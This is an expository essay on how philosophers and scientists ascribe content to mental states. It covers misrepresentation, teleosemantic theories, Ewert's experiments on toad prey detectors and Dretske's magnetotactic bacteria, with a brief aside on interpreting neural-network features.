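# What Mental Content Says a State Should Do, and What the State Does

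## What a mental content says a state should do

A fuel gauge is a simple representation, a physical thing that stands for the condition of something else. When the needle points to "half full", a half-full tank should have caused that reading, and a driver who sees it should plan accordingly, perhaps driving past the next filling station but not setting out across a desert. Either link can fail. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle stays at half while the fuel runs out. If the driver ignores the dial, the needle can be right and still make no difference to the journey.

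Philosophers and cognitive scientists describe many mental states, such as beliefs, fears and perceptions, as being about something. A description of what a state is about specifies, at least roughly, what the state should respond to and what it should cause. Only observation can show what actually produces the state and what the state actually produces. Mismatches are common. People believe falsehoods, animals attack harmless objects, and some patients assert things they never act on. In each case, one can ask whether the state went wrong or the observer misdescribed it.

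### The basic terms

The position of the needle is the vehicle, the physical state that carries the meaning. In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing across a group of cells. The content is what the vehicle represents, which for the needle is that the tank is half full. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates the distinction with a device that adds. Two physical states, p1 and p2, cause the device to enter a third, p3. An interpreter assigns the number n to p1 and m to p2. If the resulting state is always the one assigned to n + m, the device computes addition. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents, and all the causation is between the physical states.

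A content has a correctness condition, which is how things must be for the representation to be accurate. A gauge that reads half full is accurate if the tank is half full, whatever caused the reading.

People can also take different stances towards the same content. One person believes that it will rain, another hopes that it will, and a third fears that it will. These kinds of mental state are called attitudes.

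A state's content and attitude together determine its prescribed role, which is what the state should respond to and what it should bring about. Its actual causal role is what causes the state and what effects it has, including what would happen if someone set the state from outside. For example, an experimenter could push a fuel gauge's needle to "empty" and watch whether the driver stops for fuel. If the driver carries on, the needle lacks the effect it should have, however accurately it tracks the fuel level.

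Content alone prescribes very little output. Someone who believes that it will rain and someone who wants it to rain are in states with the same content, but the states call for different responses. The believer should take an umbrella, leave the garden unwatered, or move the party indoors, depending on what else they want and know. The person who wants rain should do whatever they think would bring it about and, since hardly anything would, be glad to see clouds. The inputs differ too, since a dark sky is a reason to believe that it will rain but not a reason to want it to. The two states share only their subject matter, which is rain.

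This contrast is usually called "direction of fit". Sobel and Copp quote a formula from Mark Platts, which he did not endorse, that beliefs should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit our desires. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) draws a similar distinction for much simpler states. A descriptive representation is correct when it matches how things are, and a directive representation has the function of bringing about a condition. One signal can be both. A returning honeybee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar and also sends other bees there. Shea counts the descriptive or directive mode as part of the content. The more common usage separates content from attitude, which makes it easier to say what the person expecting rain and the person wanting it have in common.

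Some attitudes other than belief and desire remove nearly all of a content's usual effects. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that it will rain should work out what would follow, but should not fetch an umbrella. Zangwill (2009) points out in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* that a visual experience of a dagger gives a person reason to believe that a dagger is there, whereas imagining one does not. Knowing only that a state is about a dagger is therefore not enough to tell whether the person in that state ought to run.

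### Why error has to be possible

If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be mistaken, because every cause would be part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who meets a small fox and forms what seems to be the belief that there is a cat. We would ordinarily say that Joan is wrong. But on the causal proposal, her state means "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true, because small foxes are now among its causes. If a raccoon causes the state tomorrow, its content will include raccoons too.

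The output side has the same problem. If the content of a desire were whatever the desire led to, no desire could go unsatisfied.

Many philosophers treat the capacity for error as essential to representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but a tree that grows two rings in one year has not made a mistake about its age; the rings have merely stopped being a good guide to it. The requirement applies to the capacity for forming beliefs rather than to each belief. Nobody can falsely believe that two and two make four, but people do believe it, and their capacity for forming beliefs about sums can also produce wrong answers.

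A state's strongest or most regular cause need not be what the state is about. The position of a fuel gauge's needle correlates most closely with the electric current in the wire behind the dashboard, but the gauge is about fuel. If it were about the current, a stuck float would never make it wrong. Shea notes that the strongest correlations of a neural representation are usually with other neural states, its immediate causes and effects. A weaker correlation can matter more. A state that only slightly raises the chance that a predator is near may be worth acting on when the alternative is death. Regularity doesn't settle what a state is about either, because a state can err in the same way every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that nothing is coloured, in which case everybody's experience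 of colour is reliable but mistaken. Mendelovici thinks that theories which tie content to what a state tracks have trouble allowing for such consistent error.

Engineers who try to read the inner states of artificial neural networks face the same difficulty. The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes a hypothetical network with a state that becomes active for horses and, occasionally, for a cow at night. A researcher who has only the correlations cannot tell whether the state means "horse" and sometimes errs, or means "horse or cow at night" and never does. One reader replied that the researcher should look at how the network uses the state. If a cow activates the state and the network then predicts a horse, it has made a mistake; if it predicts even odds of brown fur and of black and white patches, perhaps it has not. The reply has some force because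 it considers the state's effects, which correlations with the input leave out. But it relies on the content of the prediction, which the researcher also has to determine.

Error also helps explain behaviour. In an example of Shea's, a man believes it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is, and he arrives on the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. The false content of his belief explains why he missed the train and by how much. If we broadened that content until his belief counted as true, we would lose the explanation.

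### Three senses of "should"

When someone complains that a state should have been otherwise, the complaint may appeal to accuracy, to selected function or to rationality.

Accuracy is the simplest of these standards. A belief that it is sunny should occur only when it is sunny, in the sense that it is otherwise false. Philosophers dispute whether a false belief violates any real obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), hardly anyone doubts that meaningful expressions have correctness conditions, but critics deny that an "ought" follows.

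The selected function of a mechanism is the effect that explains why evolution, learning or training kept it. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a gland that cannot secrete any still has that function, which is why doctors can call it damaged. Most of a population can fall short of this standard. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, class short sight as a dysfunction even though its prevalence reaches 70 to 90 per cent in some populations. For manufactured things, they measure malfunction against what the designer intended and warranted, rather than against excellence. A $20,000 watch that loses ten seconds a day, contrary to its advertisement, malfunctions, while a cheap watch that loses a minute a day, within its warranted limits, works properly. Some theories go further and derive content itself from selected functions.

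Rationality concerns how a person's states should fit together. For example, fear is rational when one believes its object is dangerous and irrational otherwise. Zangwill calls such norms horizontal because they relate one attitude to another, and calls truth and the satisfaction of desires vertical because they relate an attitude to the world. On Zangwill's account, having an attitude is being subject to its horizontal norms, but a person can have the attitude without meeting those norms or even tending to. Someone who believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, but leaves the umbrella at home, is being irrational but may still believe that it will rain.

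A state can function properly and still be inaccurate, as when a straight stick looks bent in water to eyes that are working normally. A state can also be rational but inaccurate. In the philosophers' case of the brain in a vat, the brain's reasoning could be faultless although its beliefs about its surroundings were mostly untrue. If McKay and Dennett are right that natural selection favoured "positive illusions", the flattering beliefs that people hold about themselves beyond what the evidence supports, then a belief can also function properly without being rational.

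### Five diagnoses of a mismatch

Suppose a car runs out of fuel while its fuel gauge reads half full. An investigator might draw any of five conclusions, and the same five are available when a mental state doesn't match its supposed content.

The simplest conclusion is that the needle misrepresents the fuel level, since it stands for half a tank when the tank holds less. This can happen even when every part is working. On a steep slope, for example, the fuel collects at one end of the tank and may lift the float.

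A part malfunctions when it fails to do what it was designed, evolved or trained to do, as the stuck float does. Malfunction often leads to misrepresentation, but not always, because a float stuck at half gives a true reading whenever the tank is half full. Shea describes how animals can also misrepresent without malfunctioning. Natural selection can tune a system to give many false alarms, because missing a predator is worse than sprinting needlessly. The animal then often misrepresents its surroundings while working as it evolved to. Behaviour can also fail when the animal has represented everything correctly, if a movement goes wrong or something in the environment interferes.

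Or perhaps the investigator ascribed the wrong content. The dial shows the temperature of the engine, and was right about it.

We can identify a state's content correctly but mistake the attitude. On some machines, a pointer at "half" is an instruction to fill the tank halfway. If the tank is empty, the instruction has not been carried out, but it is not false. Similarly, a man who carries an umbrella through a dry summer more likely fears each morning that it will rain than falsely believes it will. His fear may look like a belief because both have the same content and would lead him to carry an umbrella. But if he only fears rain, a dry day does not show that he was wrong.

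Finally, there may be no representation. For example, a former owner may have glued an old dial to the dashboard as an ornament, and its needle is not connected to the tank.

A diagnosis of misrepresentation or malfunction leaves the original description of the state standing, and one event can be both. Concluding that the content or attitude was wrongly described revises that description, and concluding that there was no representation withdraws it. An investigator can nearly always explain a mismatch in more than one of these ways. Rewriting the content after each surprise ensures that no error is ever found, as Joan's fox showed. But an investigator who calls every surprise an error can keep any content at all, even the claim that the needle represents the price of gold, by accepting that the needle is nearly always wrong. So a diagnosis needs support from outside the mismatch, such as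 how the mechanism came to be there, what else the state does, or how the state behaves when conditions change.

Shea observes that psychologists often still dispute what a state represents after they agree on the causal facts. Researchers can agree on what infants respond to and how they behave, but disagree over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely keep track of what people do. Shea proposes a theory of content that would let researchers determine which description the facts support.

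The linguist Noam Chomsky would reject the question in a large class of cases. In passages that Egan quotes, he maintains that when experimenters show a frog a fly or a moving dot, there is no meaningful question about the content of the frog's inner state. On this view, calling the state a representation of a fly is only a convenient way to sort inner structures by their role in processing. Nothing in the theory relates the structure to flies, so nothing in it could count as misrepresenting a fly. Egan objects that this use of "representation" excludes too little, since intelligent systems have many kinds of inner states between input and output, and surely not all of them represent. Egan's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that scientists already describe the abilities such theories try to explain, such as seeing what is where, in terms of what the creature sees.

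## Toads that snap at cardboard: what their prey detector represents

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a frog that snaps at a moving dot has mistaken it for a fly. The common toad hunts in much the same way, and biologists know a great deal about how. From the early 1960s, the German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues showed toads pieces of black cardboard moving against a white background. Toads hunt the cardboard when it moves in the right way, and Ewert's group found cells in the toad's brain that fire when toads hunt it. Whether that firing is a mistake depends on what it represents.

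### Ewert's experiments

A hunting toad turns towards its prey, follows it, fixes its eyes on it, snaps, gulps and wipes its mouth. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) counted only the turns, reasoning that a toad has already told prey from non-prey by the time it turns. They moved a black strip around each of 20 toads at 20 degrees per second, 70 mm from the toad's eye. A toad hunting the strip must keep turning to follow it, so the number of turns per minute measures how strongly the strip attracts the toad.

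Each strip was 2.5 mm wide and between 2.5 and 25 mm long. When a strip moved along its long axis, as a worm crawls, the toads turned often. When the same strip moved broadside, they turned less, and the longer the strip was, the less they turned. The laboratory called the broadside strips "antiworms". The toads' response depends on how a strip's shape relates to its movement, so a horizontal strip is a worm when it travels sideways and an antiworm when it travels up or down.

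Wang and Ewert's *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)* (1992) used only toads that turned towards a worm-like strip of 2.5 by 30 mm 20 to 40 times in the first minute. These figures count turns, not snaps, but Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* reports that snapping depends on an object's dimensions in the same way as turning.

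To compare the two orientations, the 1978 study used the formula

D = (W − A) / (W + A)

where W is the average response to a strip moved as a worm and A is the average response to the same strip moved as an antiworm. A toad that turned 30 times for the worm and 10 times for the antiworm would score 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that it turned only for the worm, and 0 that the orientation made no difference.

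The formula works just as well for the firing rates of single cells. Ewert and colleagues compared the toads' turning with the firing of six classes of cell. Three were in the retina and one, called TH3, was in the pretectal thalamus. The other two, T5(1) and T5(2), were in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that contains a map of the visual field. For worm-like strips of increasing length, the firing of all six classes correlated with turning at 0.9, so any of them would have looked like a prey detector if the group had tested only those strips. For antiworms, the correlation was 0.2 for TH3, 0.5 for T5(1) and 0.8 for the best of the retinal classes, and only the 18 T5(2) cells reached 0.9.

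Ewert explains the T5(2) cells' selectivity as a kind of subtraction. T5(1) cells, which respond to an object's extent along its direction of movement, excite the T5(2) cells, while pretectal TH3 cells, which respond to its extent across that direction, inhibit them. If this is right, destroying the pretectal region should remove the inhibition, and the T5(2) cells should start firing at antiworms.

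Ewert's group tested this in toads that were free to move. In an intact toad, a worm-like strip made a T5(2) cell's firing climb steeply, and the toad turned shortly after the peak. An antiworm of the same size produced one or two spikes, and the toad stayed still. They then destroyed the pretectal region on the same side as the cell with an electric current. The same cell now fired in a very strong burst, the toad went on to hunt, and the cell and the toad no longer distinguished worms from antiworms. After such damage, Ewert reports, toads try to catch anything that moves and no longer flee from large objects. Schürg-Pfeiffer, in *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, notes that the machinery for catching prey still works.

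There is also evidence that activity in this part of the tectum causes hunting. When an experimenter applies an electric current to the layer containing the T5(2) cells, the toad turns or snaps although nothing is there. But the current affects whatever lies near the electrode, and Ewert doubts that one cell could trigger a snap by itself. In an inattentive toad, even a worm-like strip makes the cells fire only weakly, and the toad does not hunt.

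### Three candidate contents

Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that the firing of T5(2) cells is the vehicle, and that it represents something as being at a particular place in the visual field. They disagree about whether it represents that thing as a small elongated object moving lengthwise, as toad food, or as prey, in the sense of an animal of a kind that toads eat. A scrap of meat on a thread would be toad food but not prey, because it is nourishing but is not an animal.

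| If the firing means | It should occur when | Cardboard strip moved lengthwise | Scrap of meat pulled lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small elongated thing moving lengthwise" | something of that shape moves that way | accurate | accurate |
| "toad food" | something there would nourish a toad | error | accurate |
| "prey" | an animal that toads eat is there | error | error |

Toads would also make errors of this kind outside the laboratory. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, cites the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which tastes bad and which Collier does not count as toad prey. It sets off the T5(2) cells, and the toad attacks it. The toad is wrong about the earthworm if the firing means "prey", but right if the firing is about shape and movement. When a worm lies still, the cells do not fire, so a detector of food or prey has missed something but has not misrepresented anything.

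Toads also seem to make mistakes about place by taking the tail end for the head. A toad snaps at the leading end of a black strip on a white background, which is where a worm's head would be. If the strip is white and the background black, the toad aims at the trailing end and usually misses. Ewert points out that in both cases the toad aims at the edge where light changes to dark. If the firing represents only the position of that edge, the toad located it correctly even when it missed.

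A toad's loss of interest in a cardboard dummy is no evidence that it has discovered the dummy is not food. A toad turns less and less towards a dummy that keeps circling it, and Wang and Ewert counted it as habituated once it turned fewer than three times in a minute. But toads habituate just as readily to real prey that keeps moving in the same place.

### Selected function

Many philosophers try to settle the content by asking what the cells' selected function is, which need not include everything they regularly do. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and in our ancestors the two effects always came together. But a silent heart that pumped would have kept its owner alive, and one that only thumped would have been useless. Philosophers say there was selection *for* pumping but only selection *of* things that thump, because pumping helped cause hearts to spread and thumping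 only accompanied it.

Collier explains that a damaged organ keeps its function because it descends from organs that spread by performing it. The phrase "was selected for" therefore refers to a history. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* restricts that history to the recent past, so on this view an organ's function depends on what has lately kept it in the population, not on what its remote ancestors did. If an exact copy of a toad came together by chance, it would have no selected functions.

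Learning can also act as a kind of selection, so two toads can behave alike when only one is malfunctioning. Ewert reports that toads that learn to take food from a hand become less selective about what they hunt, as do toads with pretectal damage. In the damaged toad the inhibition has failed, but in the hand-fed toad learning has weakened it because doing so brought food, which is arguably what learning is supposed to do. A recording of the cells' responses might not distinguish the two toads.

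Teleosemantic theories use selected functions to explain what mental states represent. Roughly, if selection shaped a mechanism to produce a state when some condition holds, the state represents that condition. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both accept this, but they identify the condition in different ways.

### Millikan's account and Neander's

Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, starts with whatever uses a signal. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* sets out this reasoning for frogs, and it also applies to toads. The visual circuit produces the signal, and the machinery for turning and snapping uses it. That machinery's function is to catch food. It often fails, so Millikan considers only the past occasions on which it succeeded, because those explain why toads still have it.

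She then argues that even the simplest explanation of those successes has to mention that there was food where the toad snapped. It can leave out background conditions, such as oxygen and working muscles. So the firing represents food at that place, and the visual circuit has the function of making the cells fire when food is there. Millikan first described the frog's state as representing an edible bug and later as representing "frog food".

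On this account, a toad that snaps at cardboard makes a mistake even if every part of it works perfectly. It could make that mistake most of the time, since the failures don't change what the detector represents. Millikan also holds that simple signals, such as the honeybee's dance, both describe a situation and direct a response. The detector's firing represents that there is food and also directs the snapping mechanism to catch it. The same history therefore determines both when the detector should fire and what its firing should cause.

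Neander starts with the detector. Toads inherited these cells because the cells responded to certain things, and by "responded" Neander means that those things caused them to fire. Being edible never caused a T5(2) cell to fire. The cell responds in the same way to any two objects with the same size, shape, contrast and movement, whether or not a toad could digest them. A particular combination of shape and movement caused the firing, so the firing represents a small elongated thing moving lengthwise. Neander adds that this content fits the explanation of how the toad's visual system works. Excitation from T5(1) and inhibition from TH3 explain why a T5(2) cell is sensitive to length and width, and neither has anything to do with nutrition.

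A toad that snaps at cardboard is then not misrepresenting anything, but errors are still possible. An experimenter can make the cells fire with an electrode when nothing is there. Pretectal damage also causes errors, because the cells then fire at antiworms. If a toad with this damage sees a caterpillar that the wind is blowing sideways, its cells fire, though a healthy toad's would not. On Neander's account the firing is inaccurate, since the caterpillar is not moving lengthwise. On Millikan's account it is accurate, since the caterpillar is food, even though the circuit that produced the firing is broken.

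Collier objects that the content Neander ascribes to the toad's state doesn't explain the toad's behaviour. If someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we explain it by saying that they thought it would rain, because rain is a reason to take an umbrella. Similarly, snapping makes sense if there is prey, but it makes no particular sense in response to a small elongated thing unless such things are usually worth eating. Collier therefore ascribes both contents to the same firing. The content about shape explains how the visual system processes the scene, and the content about prey explains why snapping is an appropriate response.

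On Collier's view, a toad facing cardboard would be right about the shape and wrong about the prey, just as a person who sees a waxwork can be right that it has a beard and wrong that it is a man. But the person could learn that the figure is wax and still see the beard, whereas nothing in the T5(2) cells' firing separates the two contents. Collier also concedes that an appropriate response isn't enough for content. If prey were always everywhere and toads flicked out their tongues at random, the flicking would be appropriate, but nobody would say that the toads represented prey.

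Peter Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), proposed a test that does not depend on philosophers' intuitions. A theory of content should ascribe the contents that our best scientific explanations of an animal's behaviour require. Schulte argues that Millikan's theory fails this test for frogs in two ways. The content it ascribes omits properties the explanation needs (being small, dark and moving) and includes one it does not need (being frog food).

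Withrington accepts the test but disputes the result. Ewert and other biologists who study these animals present their work as research on how frogs and toads recognise prey. In Withrington's view, toads recognise prey animals, and small size and movement are the means by which they do so. Nutrition explains why the ability evolved, which is a separate question. On this reading, Schulte was right to reject "frog food" but should have replaced it with "prey".

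Ewert's own words settle the matter less clearly than either of them would like. Ewert prefers to call the T5(2) cells "prey-detectors" and rejects "worm detectors" because the cells respond to other things too. But Ewert's reason for the name is that their firing measures how likely an object is to fit the toad's "figural prey category", which Ewert defines by the shapes that toads hunt in experiments. A lengthwise strip of cardboard fits that category very well, so a biologist can call the cells prey detectors without implying that they go wrong when a toad snaps at cardboard.

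### Fodor's objections and his alternative

The toad's cells raise what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, as Joan's fox did in the previous section. Worms, beetles and cardboard all make the cells fire, so a purely causal theory implies that the firing means "worm or beetle or cardboard" and that firing at cardboard is not a mistake.

Fodor argued that appealing to selection does not solve this problem. The appeal is meant to work because nobody thinks that toads evolved to catch cardboard. But suppose that where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark things that moved were flies. A frog whose state meant "fly" and a frog whose state meant "small dark thing" would have snapped on the same occasions, eaten the same number of flies and left the same number of descendants. According to Fodor, nothing in that history could make one content correct and the other incorrect.

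The main reply is that selection can distinguish properties that always occur together. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy in which balls fall through a series of plates with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls are green. The toy still sorts the balls by size, because their colour makes no difference to whether they fall through. Likewise, every ancestral heart both pumped blood and made a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why we have hearts.

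This answers Fodor's general claim, but it doesn't settle what the frog's detector represents, because both properties mattered in selection. The detector responded to the fly because it was small and dark, and catching it helped the frog because the fly was nutritious. If the fly had lacked either property, the frog would have gained nothing. Neander takes the content to be the property that caused the detector to respond, while Millikan takes it to be the one that made the response useful.

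Fodor's alternative, which makes no use of history, is that Joan's "cat" state means "cat" because the foxes' connection with it depends on the cats' connection, and not the other way round. He called this asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the state only by being mistaken for cats, so if cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too. But if foxes stopped causing it, perhaps because Joan learned to tell the difference, cats would still cause it.

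Critics reply that Fodor has described a pattern without explaining it. The link between foxes and Joan's state plausibly depends on the link between cats and that state because the state means "cat". If so, the dependence cannot also be what gives the state its meaning. Fodor answered that his condition is stated without mentioning meaning, and that he was offering a sufficient condition for content, not an account of how the dependence arises.

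The proposal gives a result much like Neander's for the toad. Beetles make the T5(2) cells fire only because small elongated things moving lengthwise do. If things of that kind stopped setting off the cells, beetles would stop too, but other things of that kind would still set them off if the cells stopped responding to beetles in particular. So the firing is about the shape and movement, and firing in response to the cardboard is not a mistake. The parallel conclusion may not hold for a person's thoughts about cats, because a person can find out about a cat by hearing it or by reading a neighbour's note, and these connections don't all depend on a single appearance.

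The same reasoning could lead further than Fodor wanted. The strip sets off the cells only through a pattern of light on the retina, so perhaps the firing is about that pattern. Fodor generally answered this worry by saying that many different patterns of stimulation can lead to the same state, and no single one is essential. Ewert's results give that answer some support. T5(2) cells respond more strongly to worms than to antiworms whichever way the strip moves, and in freely moving toads, cells in the tectum respond to an object's real size when its distance varies. But the toad's visual system is simple enough that someone might list all the patterns that set off a cell, and then it is harder to say why the list should not be the content.

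### The kimus

Paul Pietroski invented a case in which what benefits an animal and what it can detect are much further apart. Creatures called kimus live among predators called snorfs. The kimus are attracted to red, so they climb a nearby hill that has something red at the top. The snorfs do not go there, so kimus that climb the hill survive, and the attraction to red spreads. But kimus cannot recognise a snorf or tell whether a place is free of snorfs.

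The state that red produces in a kimu guides its climbing, and climbing spread because it kept kimus away from snorfs. The simplest explanation of why climbing succeeded has to mention that there were no snorfs on the hill, so on Millikan's account the state should represent a snorf-free area. Millikan accepts this and sees no difficulty in it.

The trouble is what kimus would do in other circumstances. If a snorf moved to the hilltop, a kimu would still climb towards the red and walk into the snorf. If someone covered up the red, the kimu would stay at the bottom with the snorfs. Pietroski thinks this behaviour counts against saying kimus represent snorfs in any way. Most people would say a kimu likes red things, and that liking them happens to keep it safe. That description would change the attitude as well as the content, since a liking for red isn't wrong when a snorf turns up.

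A defender of Millikan could answer that representing something doesn't require the ability to recognise it. A smoke alarm can't tell a house fire from burnt toast, but it would be odd to say that it is only about smoke and that the toast was not a false alarm. This seems right to me as far as alarms go -- 

but fires produce smoke, whereas the absence of snorfs does nothing to make a hilltop red.

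Neander raised a related difficulty about hoverflies. Millikan had said that a male hoverfly's mate detector represents females. But mating with an infertile female, or with one that a bird ate soon afterwards, did nothing to spread the detector. By Millikan's own reasoning, the detector should therefore represent fertile females that are not about to be eaten. Millikan rejected this content because the detector is not sensitive to any natural sign of fertility or of a long life. Withrington finds this reply too weak, because Millikan's notion of sensitivity requires only a correlation, and the detector's activity did correlate with fertility on the occasions that mattered to selection. It is also hard to see why Millikan should reject this content for hoverflies but accept "snorf-free area" for kimus.

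Real animals resemble the kimus in this respect. Spix's disc-winged bats roost in rolled-up leaves and call to their companions from inside. Biologists who study the bats say the call conveys the location of a roost. An account based on benefit alone suggests instead that it means something like "safe from predators here", because a roost protects the bats from predators. Vervet monkeys give a particular alarm call for leopards. Nobody who studies vervets thinks the call means "hungry leopard", even though climbing a tree helps only if the leopard is likely to hunt.

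Withrington's remedy keeps Millikan's condition and adds one about causes. What a signal represents must contribute to the benefit and must also be one of the signal's normal causes. The absence of snorfs doesn't cause the kimus' state, so the state doesn't represent it. A vervet's call represents the leopard rather than the leopard's hunger, because only the leopard causes the call. On this account, the toad's cells represent prey, because prey animals cause the cells to fire and catching them benefits the toad.

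The added condition deals well with the kimus but is harder to apply to the toad. A beetle makes the cell fire because it is small, elongated and moving, and the fact that toads eat beetles has no further effect on the cell. If the condition is about which *objects* cause the firing, the beetle satisfies it and "prey" is a reasonable content. If it is about which *properties* cause the firing, "prey" fails for the same reason as "food", and only Neander's content is left. The kimus therefore give a good reason to reject contents based on benefit alone, but not much reason to prefer "prey" to "small elongated thing".

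### Whether the neuroscience needs a content

In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan thinks that Neander has won the argument among teleosemanticists, but that the toad doesn't support their theories. To explain how a toad detects prey, a scientist has to find the cells responsible and work out what makes them fire. Neither task involves the cells' evolutionary history. Researchers could not have said what the T5(2) cells were for until they had mapped the cells' responses, and by then they had explained the mechanism.

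Egan says much the same about content. Once researchers have described what makes the cells fire and what the firing does, saying that the firing represents a worm-like thing is a convenient summary of the cells' responses, which Egan calls a gloss. The gloss lets us speak of misrepresentation when something else sets off the cells, and it makes the toad's vision easier to compare with human thought, which we normally describe by its content. But scientists can say everything they want to say about the toad in causal terms.

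One might object that scientists need selected functions to say that a toad with pretectal damage has something wrong with it. Egan answers that a theory of what a system computes already supplies a standard of correctness. If an adding device responds to 57 and 43 with the state that stands for 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history. If damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned. But someone has to decide which computation the device is supposed to perform. We could describe the damaged toad's circuit as failing to pick out worm-like things, or as succeeding at responding to anything that moves. To prefer the first description, we need a reason to treat the healthy toad as the standard. Selected function is one such reason, but what is typical of toads might also serve.

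Withrington would also deny that the causal story is everything biologists want. Biologists explain why a toad turns, approaches and snaps by saying that it has recognised prey, which connects the separate movements to a single goal. Egan can accept this explanation as a useful way of talking. The strongest support for Egan's position is that the choice of content has little effect on what anyone expects to observe. Someone who thinks the firing means "food" and someone who thinks it means "small elongated thing" can agree in advance on how the cells will respond to cardboard, meat and red earthworms, and on what the toad will do next.

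## Magnetic bacteria and a trained jay: how content could explain behaviour

The American philosopher Fred Dretske spent much of the 1980s arguing that content sometimes helps explain behaviour. That is open to doubt if biologists can predict what a toad will do without settling what its prey detector represents. One of Dretske's main examples was a bacterium with a row of magnets inside it. His account implies that what the magnets indicate does not explain what a particular bacterium does, but that what a bird has learned about butterflies can explain why it leaves them alone.

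### How the bacteria reach the mud

The bacteria normally live where oxygen-poor mud meets the water above it, and oxygen-rich water can poison them. *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* (Kirschvink, 1980) reports that when something stirred up the mud and exposed them to such water, the northern species known at the time swam rapidly towards magnetic north. In the Northern Hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards to the north, so a cell that follows it returns to the mud.

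Each cell contains a chain of magnetosomes, which are tiny magnetic crystals wrapped in membrane. The species that Frankel (1987), in *Magnetite and Magnetotaxis in Bacteria and Algae*, describes in most detail typically has about 20 of them. Together they make the whole cell a compass needle. On Frankel's simplest hypothesis, the field turns the cell as it would turn any needle, and the cell just swims straight ahead. Water molecules keep knocking it off course, so its aim depends on how the magnetic energy compares with the energy of that jostling:

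a = MB / kT

Here M is the strength of the cell's magnet, B is the strength of the field, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The average cosine of the angle between the cell and the field is coth(a) − 1/a. In the earth's field at room temperature a is about 16, which gives an average of about 0.94, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The cell doesn't have to be alive to turn. Frankel reports that killed cells of a magnetic alga from Brazil still turned round when experimenters reversed the field.

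Reversing the magnetic field makes a living north-seeking bacterium swim the other way, which in New England means up. But when researchers put New England sediment inside a coil that reversed the vertical part of the field, most of the bacteria in the sediment were swimming down again within several weeks.

Frankel explains this by how the cells inherit their polarity. Genes enable a cell to build magnetosomes but don't determine which end of the chain seeks north. When a cell divides, each daughter usually receives part of the chain, and the old crystals magnetise the new ones to match. Occasionally a daughter receives none and builds a new chain, which is equally likely to have either polarity. So every generation in New England includes a few south-seekers, which normally swim up towards the surface and do badly. Inside the coil these cells swam down, and their descendants took over.

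### What the magnets indicate

Dretske used the bacteria in a 1986 paper, *Misrepresentation*. As Feser (2010) explains, he started from natural signs, which reliably indicate a condition because that condition typically causes them. Spots on the face indicate measles, and expanding metal indicates rising temperature. Natural signs can't be false, so Dretske added function to account for error. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can fail to perform that function.

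The bacterium seems to be a clear case. In its usual surroundings, the direction of its magnetosomes indicates where to find the oxygen-poor water it needs to survive. So the magnetosomes plausibly have the function of indicating where that water is. If someone holds a bar magnet so that the cell swims up to the surface and dies, the magnetosomes have misrepresented where the safe water was.

Dretske then questioned this reading, since one can equally say that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating magnetic north. They do this correctly even beside the bar magnet, because they line up with the field around them. The usual connection between that field and oxygen has failed, and this connection is a fact about the planet, not about the bacterium. The magnetosomes helped the cell's ancestors by indicating the field and thereby indicating where oxygen was low, so the history seems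 to fit both descriptions. Millikan and Neander would disagree here as they did over the toad. DeLancey notes in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that oxygen does not cause the direction of the magnetosomes, a fact that makes the case awkward for Dretske.

Dretske thought that more complicated animals could escape the problem. Suppose the sight, smell or sound of a predator can set off an inner state in an animal. The state doesn't indicate any one of these cues, because it often occurs without that cue. If the animal can learn new cues, the state doesn't indicate "that sight or that smell or that sound" either, because the list keeps changing. The predator is the one thing the state goes on indicating. The bacterium, as Dretske describes it, has a single route to oxygen-poor water and cannot learn another.

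Biologists have since complicated the account Dretske relied on. In the summers of 2003 to 2005, researchers sampled water from Salt Pond, a marine pond in Massachusetts. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), they found high concentrations of bacteria that swam towards magnetic south when exposed to high levels of oxygen. One kind, which they nicknamed the barbell for its shape, lived alongside magnetic bacteria that biologists had already described. On the accepted model, bacteria in Massachusetts that swim south from oxygen-rich water would move up, towards even more oxygen.

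Frankel's account predicts a few south-seekers. Dense populations of them are much harder to dismiss as defective cells, because cells that regularly swim to their deaths don't become numerous. The researchers watched the bacteria swim only in the laboratory, and cautioned that they might behave differently in the pond. Still, the simplest explanation is that the textbook was wrong about the function of at least some of these magnets.

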